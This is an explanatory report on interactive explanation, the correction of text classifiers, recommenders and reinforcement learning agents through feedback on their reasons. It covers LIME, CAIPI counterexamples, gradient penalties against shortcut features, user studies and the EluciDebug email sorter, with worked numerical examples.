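# Interactive explanation: correcting text classifiers, recommenders and reinforcement learning agents through feedback on their reasons

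## What does it mean to correct a model through its explanation?

Interactive explanation lets people correct a machine learning system by giving feedback on the reasons it gives for its output. The system shows a person a decision and the reasons for it, the person corrects either or both, and the correction changes the system. Researchers have built such systems mainly for classifying text and images, recommending things like films and music, and training software agents by trial and error. The work combines two older fields. Explainable AI develops methods for making a model's decisions understandable to people, and interactive machine learning lets people train models in quick rounds of feedback. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out that explainable AI leaves people as passive observers and that most research in interactive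 machine learning does not consider explanations.

For example, Alice has an email program that sorts her messages into folders, including one for a hockey pool and one for a project at work. Her colleague Bob writes to her about both, but so far mostly about hockey. When he writes about the project, the program files his message under "hockey" because of his name. Alice can move the message to the project folder, or she can tell the program to ignore Bob's name. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar case to show that if Alice only moves the message, she has to hope the program picks up the topic, and not the sender, as the reason.

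Alice's program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It learned to do so from training data, here messages already sorted into the right folders. Its features are the parts of a message it uses, such as words and the sender's name. Alice gives label feedback when she moves the message, because this supplies the right answer for one case. Ruling out Bob's name is feature feedback, which concerns what the classifier should use. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with "this should be in Personal" and "because it's from Mom".

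Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the program is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-counting model that many early studies used. It estimates each word's probability in a folder from the number of times the word occurs there, plus one so that no probability is zero. Bob's name occurs eight times in the hockey folder and never in the project folder. If the folders hold about the same number of words, the name favours hockey by 9 to 1. When Alice moves one of Bob's messages to the project folder, the odds become 9 to 2, so his next message may well be misfiled again. Every other word in the moved message, including "attached" and "Thursday", also counts a little more towards the project. Alice would have to move eight messages to cancel the effect of the name, whereas feature feedback does it at once.

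The whole exchange runs as a loop:

1. The model makes a prediction. Bob's message goes to "hockey".
2. The program displays the reason, for instance by highlighting Bob's name as the strongest evidence.
3. Alice corrects the folder, the reason or both.
4. The program updates the model, by changing a weight directly or by training again.
5. The program shows what the correction changed, including any other messages that now belong elsewhere.

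Designers can easily leave out the last step, showing Alice what her correction changed, but a single word may affect hundreds of messages and she cannot foresee them all. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that labelled passages of transcripts and, after each correction, put a black dot beside every prediction that had changed. People also need to see that their feedback had an effect. The paper cites a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to make no difference.

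### How a model's reasons become visible

For a simple classifier, the reasons are already there in the arithmetic. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, write the naive Bayes score of a folder *k* as a sum:

score(*k*) = Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼₖ xⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is 1 if word *j* occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and *wⱼₖ* is the weight the model has learned for that word and that folder. The model assigns the message to the folder with the highest score. Each word's contribution to the sum is a feature attribution, a measure of how much one part of the input contributed to the output.

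A neural network contains no such readable sum, so a separate method has to construct one. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one message, LIME makes many copies of it with random words missing and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a short weighted list of words that reproduces those outputs as well as possible, with copies close to the original counting most. Formally, for a model *f* and a message *x*, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

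L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

where π*ₓ* measures closeness to *x*, L is the error that *g* makes in imitating *f* near *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. The result is an approximation, and it holds only in the neighbourhood of that one message.

A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, compare a local explanation to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without trying to pass on all her medical knowledge. Their example of a global explanation comes from a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its makers could plot the effect of each feature as a curve, and one curve unexpectedly showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. This was probably because patients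 with asthma got prompt and aggressive treatment, which the data did not record. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero, or add a feature for whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient and then retrain the model.

The asthma effect is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Ordinary tests tend to miss shortcuts because the test data usually contain the same pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

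It is partly up to the person to judge whether a pattern is a shortcut. In the 2007 email study, one rule learned from a real mailbox sent everything from a particular colleague to the "Resume" folder. This rule has the same form as the one about Bob, yet one participant called it "a really good filter". It may have been, if the colleague only wrote about hiring. The software cannot determine this from the mailbox alone, which is the main argument for asking a person.

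### Recommenders and reinforcement learning agents

A recommender chooses items that a person may like, such as films or songs. It stores that person's tastes in a user profile, which it updates from their ratings and choices. A dislike works much like label feedback, since it marks one item as wrong without giving a reason. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes how Vig, Sen and Riedl added richer feedback to a film site, where users could give critiques such as "Like this, but less violent" that name the feature they want changed.

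A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, so there is no list of right answers for a person to correct. The agent, say a simulated robot in a kitchen, is in a state (which ingredients are on the table), takes an action (picking up a bowl) and receives a reward, which is a number. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, to collect more reward in the long run. A programmer usually writes the reward function, but a person can also judge the agent's actions as good or bad, which is called evaluative feedback. On its own, this feedback carries little information, because the agent cannot tell from a bad mark whether it picked the wrong object or the right object at the wrong moment.

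People seem to notice when rewards don't let them give the guidance they want to give. Amershi and colleagues recount a 2008 experiment in which Thomaz and Breazeal asked users to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving rewards. The instructions said that users could not tell the robot which action to take, but users tried to anyway by rewarding objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl. The robot learned significantly better after the researchers changed it to accept these hints.

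### Who explains to whom

In this literature, "explanation" can refer to a model's reasons shown to a person, who may then understand or distrust the model, or to a person's reasons given to a model, which may then learn from them. Stumpf and colleagues described both directions in 2007 and asked that each explanation be usable by its receiver. Many studies include only one direction, and their titles do not always make clear which.

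| Method | Does the person see the model's reasons? | Does the model receive the person's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning: the model selects cases and a person labels them | No | No |
| LIME used alone | Yes | No |
| Training on rationales: annotators mark the phrases that justify each label | No | Yes |
| Explanatory debugging: the loop in Alice's email program | Yes | Yes |

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "interactive" for two abilities, exploring a model's workings step by step and adapting the model. Weld and Bansal describe a dialogue that involves only exploration. A user asks why a classifier labels a photograph as a fish, suspects that it is relying on the background, asks which training images influenced it, and then removes the background to see whether the answer changes. The user learns about the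 classifier without changing it. Weld and Bansal also want users to be able to adjust the model, but they treat this as a further action. In this report, an explanation is interactive only if the person's response to it affects the model.

In a mixed case, a study shows people the model's reasons but accepts only labels in return, so any benefit has to come through better labels. Many studies replace people with a simulated user, a program that usually gives error-free feedback. Such an experiment can show that a model is able to use a correction, but not whether people would supply it.

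Query-by-Browsing, a tool that infers a database query from records the user picks as examples, supports explanation in both directions. Dix wrote about the tool's local explanations of its own output, and a few weeks later announced in *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (2025) that users could now tell its learning component which features of their examples were significant.

### Four ways in which methods differ

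Even among methods that close the loop there is a lot of variety. Teso and colleagues sort them along four dimensions.

Algorithms for correcting a model through its explanation differ in purpose. They may help a person train a model from scratch, debug one that misbehaves, or edit one that an expert wants to change. Debugging might mean correcting an image classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow behind it, as there was behind the wolves in the training photographs. The purpose affects how far the method relies on the person's feedback. Methods for learning usually allow for imperfect feedback, while methods for editing tend to assume an expert whose changes the model should follow.

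Another dimension is the kind of explanation the machine gives. It may be a feature attribution, a set of influential training examples, a rule, or a score for each of several higher-level concepts (such as whether a loan applicant is "a professional"). A rule for loans might be "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". Rules are global explanations, and the other three are local.

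The human feedback also varies, from a new value for a weight, to additional examples, to a complete explanation written by an expert. When people are shown a rule, they can edit its clauses. The survey describes a method by Daly and colleagues that lets users raise an age threshold, delete a clause about gender or add one about employment.

Finally, methods differ in how they incorporate the feedback. EluciDebug, an email sorter from 2015, changes the word weights as the user directs. CAIPI, a method for models whose workings are hidden, adds altered copies of the corrected example to the training data. Other methods add a penalty to the training objective or prevent the model from using a feature. Daly and colleagues leave the model unchanged, store the user's edits as a layer on top of it and apply them to new cases. This avoids retraining, but results got worse when the behaviour users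 wanted was far from that of the underlying model.

The dimensions are related, in that methods for learning tend to use local explanations, methods for editing tend to use rules, and methods for debugging use both. But knowing one dimension does not determine the others, and the same mark on the same patch of snow can lead to new training data in one method and a penalty in another. So saying that a system "learns from corrected explanations" leaves most of its design unspecified. Teso and colleagues drew up the scheme in 2022, mostly from work on classifiers, and they refer readers elsewhere for recommenders.

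### Where the idea came from

People were giving models reasons before models commonly explained their own outputs. In 1996 Maclin and Shavlik let users advise a reinforcement learning agent in a programming language, and in 2001 Ware and colleagues let people build a classifier by hand with the help of visualisations. Fails and Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into research on human-computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their tool, Crayons, let people with no technical background train an image classifier. The user painted some pixels as foreground or background, the classifier labelled the rest, and the user painted again where it was wrong. Amershi and colleagues describe this style as rapid, focused and incremental. The user saw only outputs and gave only labels, with no reasons exchanged.

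In a 2007 study, Stumpf and colleagues asked what people would tell a model if nothing restricted them. They printed 122 emails from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, each with the folder that a classifier had chosen and an explanation of the choice. Thirteen students without a computer science background went through them with pens, thinking aloud. They made 331 suggestions, of which just over half were to use different words and 12% were to change how much a word counted. Some went beyond anything the classifiers could represent, such as filing a reply in the same folder as the message it answered. The researchers judged that existing algorithms could use roughly half of the suggestions, and some of those only with extra knowledge about which words belong to a topic.

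Using the students' comments did not reliably improve the classifiers. In the 2009 follow-up, Stumpf and colleagues fed the comments on words and weights into naive Bayes classifiers and tested them on 371 other emails. When they imposed the comments as constraints on the weights, accuracy was on average 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with the corrected labels alone. Students had often named words that the model already relied on, and some constraints pushed its other weights to worse values. A different method treated the student as a second classifier working beside the first. With feedback on keyword explanations, it beat label feedback for 11 of the 13 students. The test was small, with two folders and at most 11 corrected emails per student, but it shows that a person's sensible comment can fail to improve the model.

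Explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2010, made correction a continuous exchange, in which the program explains how it reached a decision and the user explains where in that process it went wrong. They tested the idea on 74 people who labelled transcripts with the help of a classifier related to naive Bayes. All four versions of the tool showed the model's main reasons and let users give their own, but only one did significantly better than a model trained on the corrected labels alone. That version also showed how certain each prediction was and how the labels were distributed. It improved the classifier's score by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. Adding more detail about the model's logic gave no significant gain, with or without the information on certainty. Many of the corrections people made with the other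 three versions hurt the classifier more than they helped it, and Kulesza and colleagues left open how a program could guide users towards helpful corrections.

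## How does a corrected explanation change the model?

After a person rejects a reason, such as the sender's name in Alice's mail, an algorithm has to change the model to reflect that judgement. Researchers mostly do this by adding training examples in which the rejected feature varies while the label stays the same, by adding a term to the training objective that penalises use of the feature, or by editing the model itself.

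More labels often cannot replace a corrected explanation. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a set of images, five pixels by five, in which two rules always gave the same label. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A model can follow either rule and get every label right, so more labels from this set cannot show which rule the person means. The network they trained learned the corner rule every time.

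Photographs can mislead a classifier in a similar way, as with the wolves on snow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds by the background. It lists spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour as other names for a shortcut. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

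### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced, changes only the training data. It extends active learning and was the first method of what they called explanatory interactive learning: training in which the model shows a prediction with its reasons and the person corrects either. One round goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
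2. Select an unlabelled example, usually one about which the classifier is uncertain.
3. Compute the prediction and explain it with LIME.
4. Show the person the example, the prediction and the explanation, and collect corrections.
5. Turn the corrections into new labelled examples and add them to the training set.
6. Train again, and repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

The person's task in step 4 depends on the case. If the model is right for the right reasons, the person corrects nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label, as in ordinary active learning. CAIPI assumes that the explanation is also wrong but does not ask the person to correct it. The new case is a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons, where the person marks every part of the input that is relevant according to the explanation but should not matter.

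For each part of the example that the person rejects, CAIPI adds *c* copies of the example, called counterexamples, to the training set. In each copy, it replaces the rejected part with a random value, an alternative value, or the value from another training example of the same class, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the label. If the person rejects two words and *c* is 3, the training set gains six examples.

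The method changes only the data, so it works with any classifier and any local explanation. EXPAND applies a related idea to reinforcement learning agents. The approach requires a larger training set and someone who knows how to alter one part of an input without changing the right answer. That is easy for a patch of pixels but much less obvious for a patient's history of asthma. Teso and Kersting also warn that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, when the model has learned little, and may draw people's attention to the wrong things. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

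### Penalising the attribution

Ross and colleagues left the data alone and changed what training optimises. Their explanation of a prediction is its input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A large gradient at a pixel means that the model is sensitive to that pixel. LIME took about 1.5 seconds to explain one image of a handwritten digit on their laptop, and the gradient took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so an algorithm can afford to compute it for every example at every step of training. The full training objective, or loss, is

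L(*θ*, *X*, *y*, *A*) = − Σₙ Σₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *Aₙⱼ* · ∂/∂*xₙⱼ* Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ* )² + λ₂ Σᵢ *θᵢ*²

Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the classes and *j* over the parts of an input, such as pixels or words. *X* is the collection of all inputs, and *xₙⱼ* is part *j* of example *n*. The label *yₙₖ* is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, *ŷₙₖ* is the model's probability for that class, and the *θᵢ* are the model's weights. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights.

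The middle term contains the person's feedback. *A* is a mask of zeros and ones, where *Aₙⱼ* = 1 means "part *j* should not matter for example *n*", and ∂/∂*xₙⱼ* is the gradient with respect to that part. Where the mask is 0, the product is zero, so the term adds no penalty for using that part. Where the mask is 1, any sensitivity to that part adds to the loss. An example that nobody has annotated has a row of zeros in *A*, so a person can annotate a few examples and leave the rest.

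Ross and colleagues gave a reason for each of these choices. They shrink the gradients of irrelevant features but do not enlarge those of relevant ones, because a relevant feature's gradient is often rightly small when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They give each example its own row in the mask because a feature can matter in one example and not in another. They penalise the marked features instead of removing them because a person's marks may be imprecise.

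The weight λ₁ is hard to set. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but those data usually contain the same shortcut, so this method favours a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ outweighed the labels and reduced the model to guessing.

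They also use the penalty when nobody knows the right reason. Their algorithm trains a model, marks the features that model relied on most as irrelevant, then trains another, and repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that work for different reasons, instead of drawing masks before training.

### Editing the model directly

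A direct edit changes the model without retraining. The user of EluciDebug changes a word's weight, and the doctor in the pneumonia example sets the asthma term to zero. Such edits need a component that represents the unwanted feature, which a simple classifier has and a neural network usually lacks. FIND addresses this for neural text classifiers by letting people switch off learned features. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) targets fields such as medical diagnosis, where retraining or collecting more labels is often impractical. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time, which people can then edit.

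An edit to a component of the model takes effect immediately and exactly as specified. This helps if the person is right and the component does only one thing. If the component also carries legitimate information, the edit destroys that too, and the rest of the model has not been adjusted to compensate.

### One shortcut corrected three ways

A small invented example shows how the results differ. Alice's program now scores each message as *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* and files it under the project if the score is positive and under hockey if it is negative. The topic feature *x₁* is 0.5 for messages with project vocabulary and −0.5 for messages with hockey vocabulary. The sender feature *x₂* is 1 for Carol, who has only written about the project, and −1 for Bob, who has only written about hockey. Training aims for a score of 1 on project messages and −1 on hockey messages. If several pairs of weights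 achieve this, it picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares.

Both kinds of message lead to the same equation, 0.5*w₁* + *w₂* = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy it are *w₁* = 0.4 and *w₂* = 0.8. Carol's project message scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and most of that comes from her name. When Bob writes about the project, his message scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and is classified as hockey.

Alice can prevent this before Bob writes. The program shows her Carol's message, correctly filed, with the sender as the main reason, and she marks the sender as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the message, replaces Carol with Bob and keeps the label. The copy is the same message that Alice would otherwise have had to wait for and relabel. It adds the equation 0.5*w₁* − *w₂* = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2*w₂* = 0, so the sender's weight is zero and the topic's weight rises to 2. Teso and Kersting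 explain their method with the same argument in geometric terms. If two examples differ only in the marked feature and must get the same score, the model's weights have to be perpendicular to the difference between them.

The penalty leaves the data unchanged. In a linear model the gradient of the score with respect to the sender is *w₂*, so the penalty is a multiple of *w₂*². (Ross and colleagues use the gradient of the log-probabilities, which would make the arithmetic messier.) Training now finds the weights that satisfy the original equation and minimise *w₁*² + *w₂*² + λ*w₂*², where λ is the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary term that keeps weights small. The solution is *w₁* = 0.5*m* and *w₂* = *m*/(1 + λ), with *m* = 1/(0.25 + 1/(1 + λ)).

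| Correction | Topic weight | Sender weight | Score of Bob's project message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| One counterexample | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 9 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Penalty, λ = 99 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Sender weight set to zero by hand | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A weak penalty leaves the message's folder undecided. A strong one gives nearly the same result as the counterexample, although the sender always keeps a little influence. The manual edit puts the message in the right folder but with a low score, because the topic weight stays at the small value the model learned while it could rely on the sender. The counterexample works unrealistically well here because the model can fit every message exactly. In a real mailbox, a single counterexample would compete with hundreds of messages in which the sender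 predicts the folder.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Most tests of these methods use simulated users. The researchers plant a shortcut in the data, so they know exactly which pixels to mark as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues did this by putting a small grey square in a random corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small neural network that reached 96% on the ordinary test images got 55% on these. When it was penalized for relying on the squares, it returned to its ordinary accuracy.

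In an experiment on tiny coloured images, a network could classify the images by either a corner rule or a top-middle rule. Marking about 1,000 examples, 5% of the set, was enough to move the network from one rule to the other, and 50 were enough if every training batch included them. With a mask that ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But when the mask ruled out the corners, accuracy on small training sets fell. The network then had to learn the top-middle rule, which 24 colourings satisfy, whereas only four satisfy the corner rule. So correct feedback can slow learning if it points to a harder rule.

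Teso and Kersting repeated the planted-square test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) gives the results. Without corrections, a simple network got 48% of the test images right. Adding one counterexample for every training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. Five brought no further gain. The simulated user corrected the whole training set at once, so the experiment tested the effect of the added data but not of the interaction.

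Two further experiments did run the full loop. In the one on the coloured images, corrections had little effect on a classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but they clearly steered a classifier that tends to use few features towards whichever rule the simulated user had in mind. Teso and Kersting concluded that feedback works only if the model can represent the intended concept cleanly. The other experiment trained a simple linear model on messages about atheism and Christianity. Throughout training, the model's explanations matched a list of relevant words better with corrections than without. A statistical procedure chose the words on that list, about a fifth of the vocabulary, so the experiment did not test whether people would agree with the model's reasons.

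Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on the same data. The results for clothing images with planted squares, with a convolutional network (the standard type for images at the time), include these:

| Method | Test accuracy | Wrong-reason score under LIME |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3% | 57.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 27.4 |
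| Penalty on a Grad-CAM heat map | 78.6% | 38.1 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 31.1 |
| Reward for using the right region (HINT) | 58.2% | 51.4 |

The same network reached 89.1% when trained without planted squares from the start. Grad-CAM, an explanation method, shows which areas of an image most affected a late layer of the network. The wrong-reason score measures how strongly an explanation highlights the planted square. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that HINT's reward was too weak to overcome the shortcut, and point out that rewarding a model for using the right region does not ensure that it avoids the wrong one.

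Friedrich and colleagues also tested arbitrary marks, which should change the model very little if the method is good. One method, CDEP, which penalises a different kind of attribution, improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 percentage points with arbitrary marks and by 18.2 with correct ones, so the content of the feedback hardly mattered. With another method, based on a second-order gradient that takes more computation, arbitrary marks lowered accuracy by 22 points. When the simulated user marked only part of the square, the gradient penalty kept almost all of its benefit, while the gain from counterexamples dropped from 20 points to 6.7, because the altered copies still contained the rest of the square. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images, considerably fewer than counterexamples did. These results favour the gradient penalty for models that allow it, but counterexamples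 remain the option for models that have no gradient.

### Does the model stop using the shortcut?

A cleaner explanation does not guarantee a better model. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the gradient penalty reduced the wrong-reason score to zero when they measured it with input gradients, the explanation that training had optimised. The score was 27.4 with LIME and 24.2 with Grad-CAM. Accuracy had fully recovered, so either these other explanations were misleading or the model still relied partly on the square in a way the test did not detect.

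On ISIC19, a collection of skin images in which coloured patches serve as a shortcut, the penalty halved the wrong-reason score measured with input gradients, from 33.2 to 16.6, but accuracy stayed at about 88%. There was no version of the data without the shortcut for comparison. The explanations also showed that the corrected model relied on the dark corners of some images, which nobody had marked.

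*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still treats it as an empirical question whether optimising explanations changes a model's decision strategy as intended. It notes that earlier work often judged success by how well explanations agree with human annotations, but such agreement does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

The most careful test on a naturally occurring shortcut comes from plant science. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to recognise a leaf disease of sugar beet from 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than colour photographs. Its 99% accuracy made them suspicious. Grad-CAM showed that for diseased samples the network was using the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently once the leaf was infected. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, and the researchers used this one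 judgement to make a mask for each image and added the penalty. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the network now used the leaf, often the disease spots themselves.

To test whether this was an improvement, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images. With a fill based on the average of the background areas, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With a fill based on the average of whole images, they scored 50% and 82%. This is good evidence that the correction changed what the network used. The correction did not work on ordinary colour versions of the same images, where no setting of the penalty fully stopped the network from using the background. The colour images may have held too little information about the disease for the network to classify them without using the gel.

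In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) applied CAIPI, the penalty and a combination of both to 1,830 photographs of single people, labelled male or female. The simulated user marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. The uncorrected network was 74.6% accurate. Of 22 corrected versions, two did slightly better, with 75.4% and 74.9%, and the others did worse, down to 62.9%. The explanations usually improved. In the best case, the overlap between the highlighted area and the person rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that version was only 66.1% accurate.

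Satriani and colleagues interpret the results as a gain in fairness with a small loss of accuracy. In the version with the best overlap, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But there were more errors overall, so the number of misclassified women rose from about 14 to about 18 per 100 test images. The test photographs came from the same collection and presumably contained the same misleading backgrounds, which would inflate the uncorrected network's accuracy, so it is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy matters. Clothing also counted as part of the person, so the feedback could not steer the network away from using it.

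### What people conclude from the explanations

Neither of the two user studies that accompany this work let participants correct a model. Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 students on a deep learning course, who watched a simulated model learn to classify small black-and-white images. An image was positive if its two top corners were white. Each student saw three sessions with the same images, predictions and labels but different explanations. In each session, the predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

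| What the session showed | Learned to classify correctly | Learned the right rule | Want to check more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Explanations that came to match the rule | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Explanations that never matched the rule | 29% | 12% | 41% |

With 17 students, each answer accounts for about six percentage points, so the first two rows differ by a few students. The drop in the last row is much larger.

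Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study and ran it online with 106 people, each of whom saw only one of the three versions. People who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less than the other two groups, and their belief that it had learned the right rule did not rise significantly even as its accuracy climbed to 100%. Correct explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanations, so the larger study supports only half of the earlier result. Participants noticed when the model was right for the wrong reasons, as CAIPI needs its users to do, but they knew the correct rule in advance and the images had only nine pixels.

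### When a reason teaches more than a label

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) study the value of reasons mathematically by analysing a protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues defined in 2018. In each round, an algorithm predicts a label for a new example and justifies it by pointing to an earlier example with that label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher supplies the right label and a feature that separates the two examples. For example, if the algorithm labels a horse a zebra and points to a picture of an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that the animal is a horse and, unlike the zebra, has no stripes. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato measure difficulty by the number of mistakes that the best possible algorithm makes in the worst case.

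For some problems the advantage over labels is unlimited. Suppose that each example is an endless list of yes-or-no features and that the label is the value of one of them, but the algorithm is not told which. It starts with two labelled examples, one with "no" everywhere (label 0) and one with "yes" everywhere (label 1). It predicts 0 for each new example and gives the all-"no" example as its reason. After the first mistake, the teacher names the deciding feature, and the algorithm makes no more mistakes. With labels alone, an adversary who chooses the examples can force a mistake in every round, because each label still leaves infinitely many candidate features.

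The gap is smaller when the list of candidate features is finite. With 1,024 candidates, an algorithm that learns from labels can predict the label that most of the remaining candidates imply. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes. One reason therefore replaces up to ten labels, or up to 20 if there are about a million features.

All of this relies on a cooperative teacher. When the algorithm makes its first mistake, the new example may have hundreds of features that the all-"no" example lacks, and naming any of them would satisfy the protocol. The proof depends on the teacher always naming the one that decides the label. A less helpful teacher might only ever name a feature that is unique to the new example, like saying "it is this particular horse". Bar Oz and colleagues prove that such feedback helps the algorithm no more than labels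 alone. The algorithm also has to know in advance what kinds of answers the teacher might give.

A teacher's faulty answers can cause the algorithm to make many more mistakes. If the best algorithm makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the teacher gives a faulty answer in up to *k* rounds, Bar Oz and colleagues show that a simple algorithm makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes. For *d* = 10 and *k* = 5 that is 65. They also construct problems in which no algorithm can do much better, so each faulty answer adds about *d* mistakes. With labels alone, each wrong label adds only about one mistake when there are many wrong labels. The difference arises because an example with a wrong label can later serve as the algorithm's own justification, and the features that the teacher then names against it carry no information. For some problems, a faulty answer adds no more mistakes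 than it does with labels alone. Which property of a problem decides this is still an open question.

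## How can a user correct a text classifier word by word?

A naive Bayes classifier treats each word of a message as separate evidence, so a program can display that evidence and let the user change it one word at a time. The best-documented example is EluciDebug, a research prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. Kulesza and colleagues built it in 2015 to test explanatory debugging, which Teso and colleagues call the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning.

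### How EluciDebug sorts a message

EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, a version of the algorithm that counts how often each word occurs. For each folder, it does the following:

1. Take the folder's share of all the messages filed so far, Pr(*c*).
2. For each word *w* in the new message, estimate how probable the word is in that folder: Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*). Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder and *p* is a smoothing term, usually 1. The sums run over all the words that the classifier uses.
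3. Multiply these probabilities together, counting a word twice if it occurs twice.
4. Multiply the result by the folder's share from step 1.

The folder with the highest result wins. Dividing each result by the total for both folders turns it into a percentage.

The smoothing term has the same effect as adding invented occurrences of the word to the folder, and it changes when a user corrects a word.

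Suppose that Alice's two folders hold five messages each and that her program uses only four words.

| Word | Times in hockey | Probability in hockey | Times in project | Probability in project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 8 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| game | 7 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| budget | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 5 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| report | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 10 | 11/20 = 0.55 |

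Each folder has 16 real occurrences and four invented ones, so the denominators are 20. Bob then sends a message about the project that contains his name and "budget" once each. Hockey scores 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 and the project scores 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The folders are the same size, so step 4 makes no difference, and the program files the message under hockey with 60% certainty.

EluciDebug explains such a prediction with a cloud of the message's words. The size of a word reflects the ratio between its two probabilities, and its colour shows which folder it favours. Bob's name favours hockey by 9 to 1 and "budget" favours the project by 6 to 1, so the name would appear larger. A bar chart below the cloud shows how many messages each folder holds.

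### What happens when the user moves a bar

A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder that shows the word's probability in that folder. Users can add words, delete them or drag the bars. When a user drags a bar up, EluciDebug raises the smoothing term for the word in that folder, as if the word had occurred there more often.

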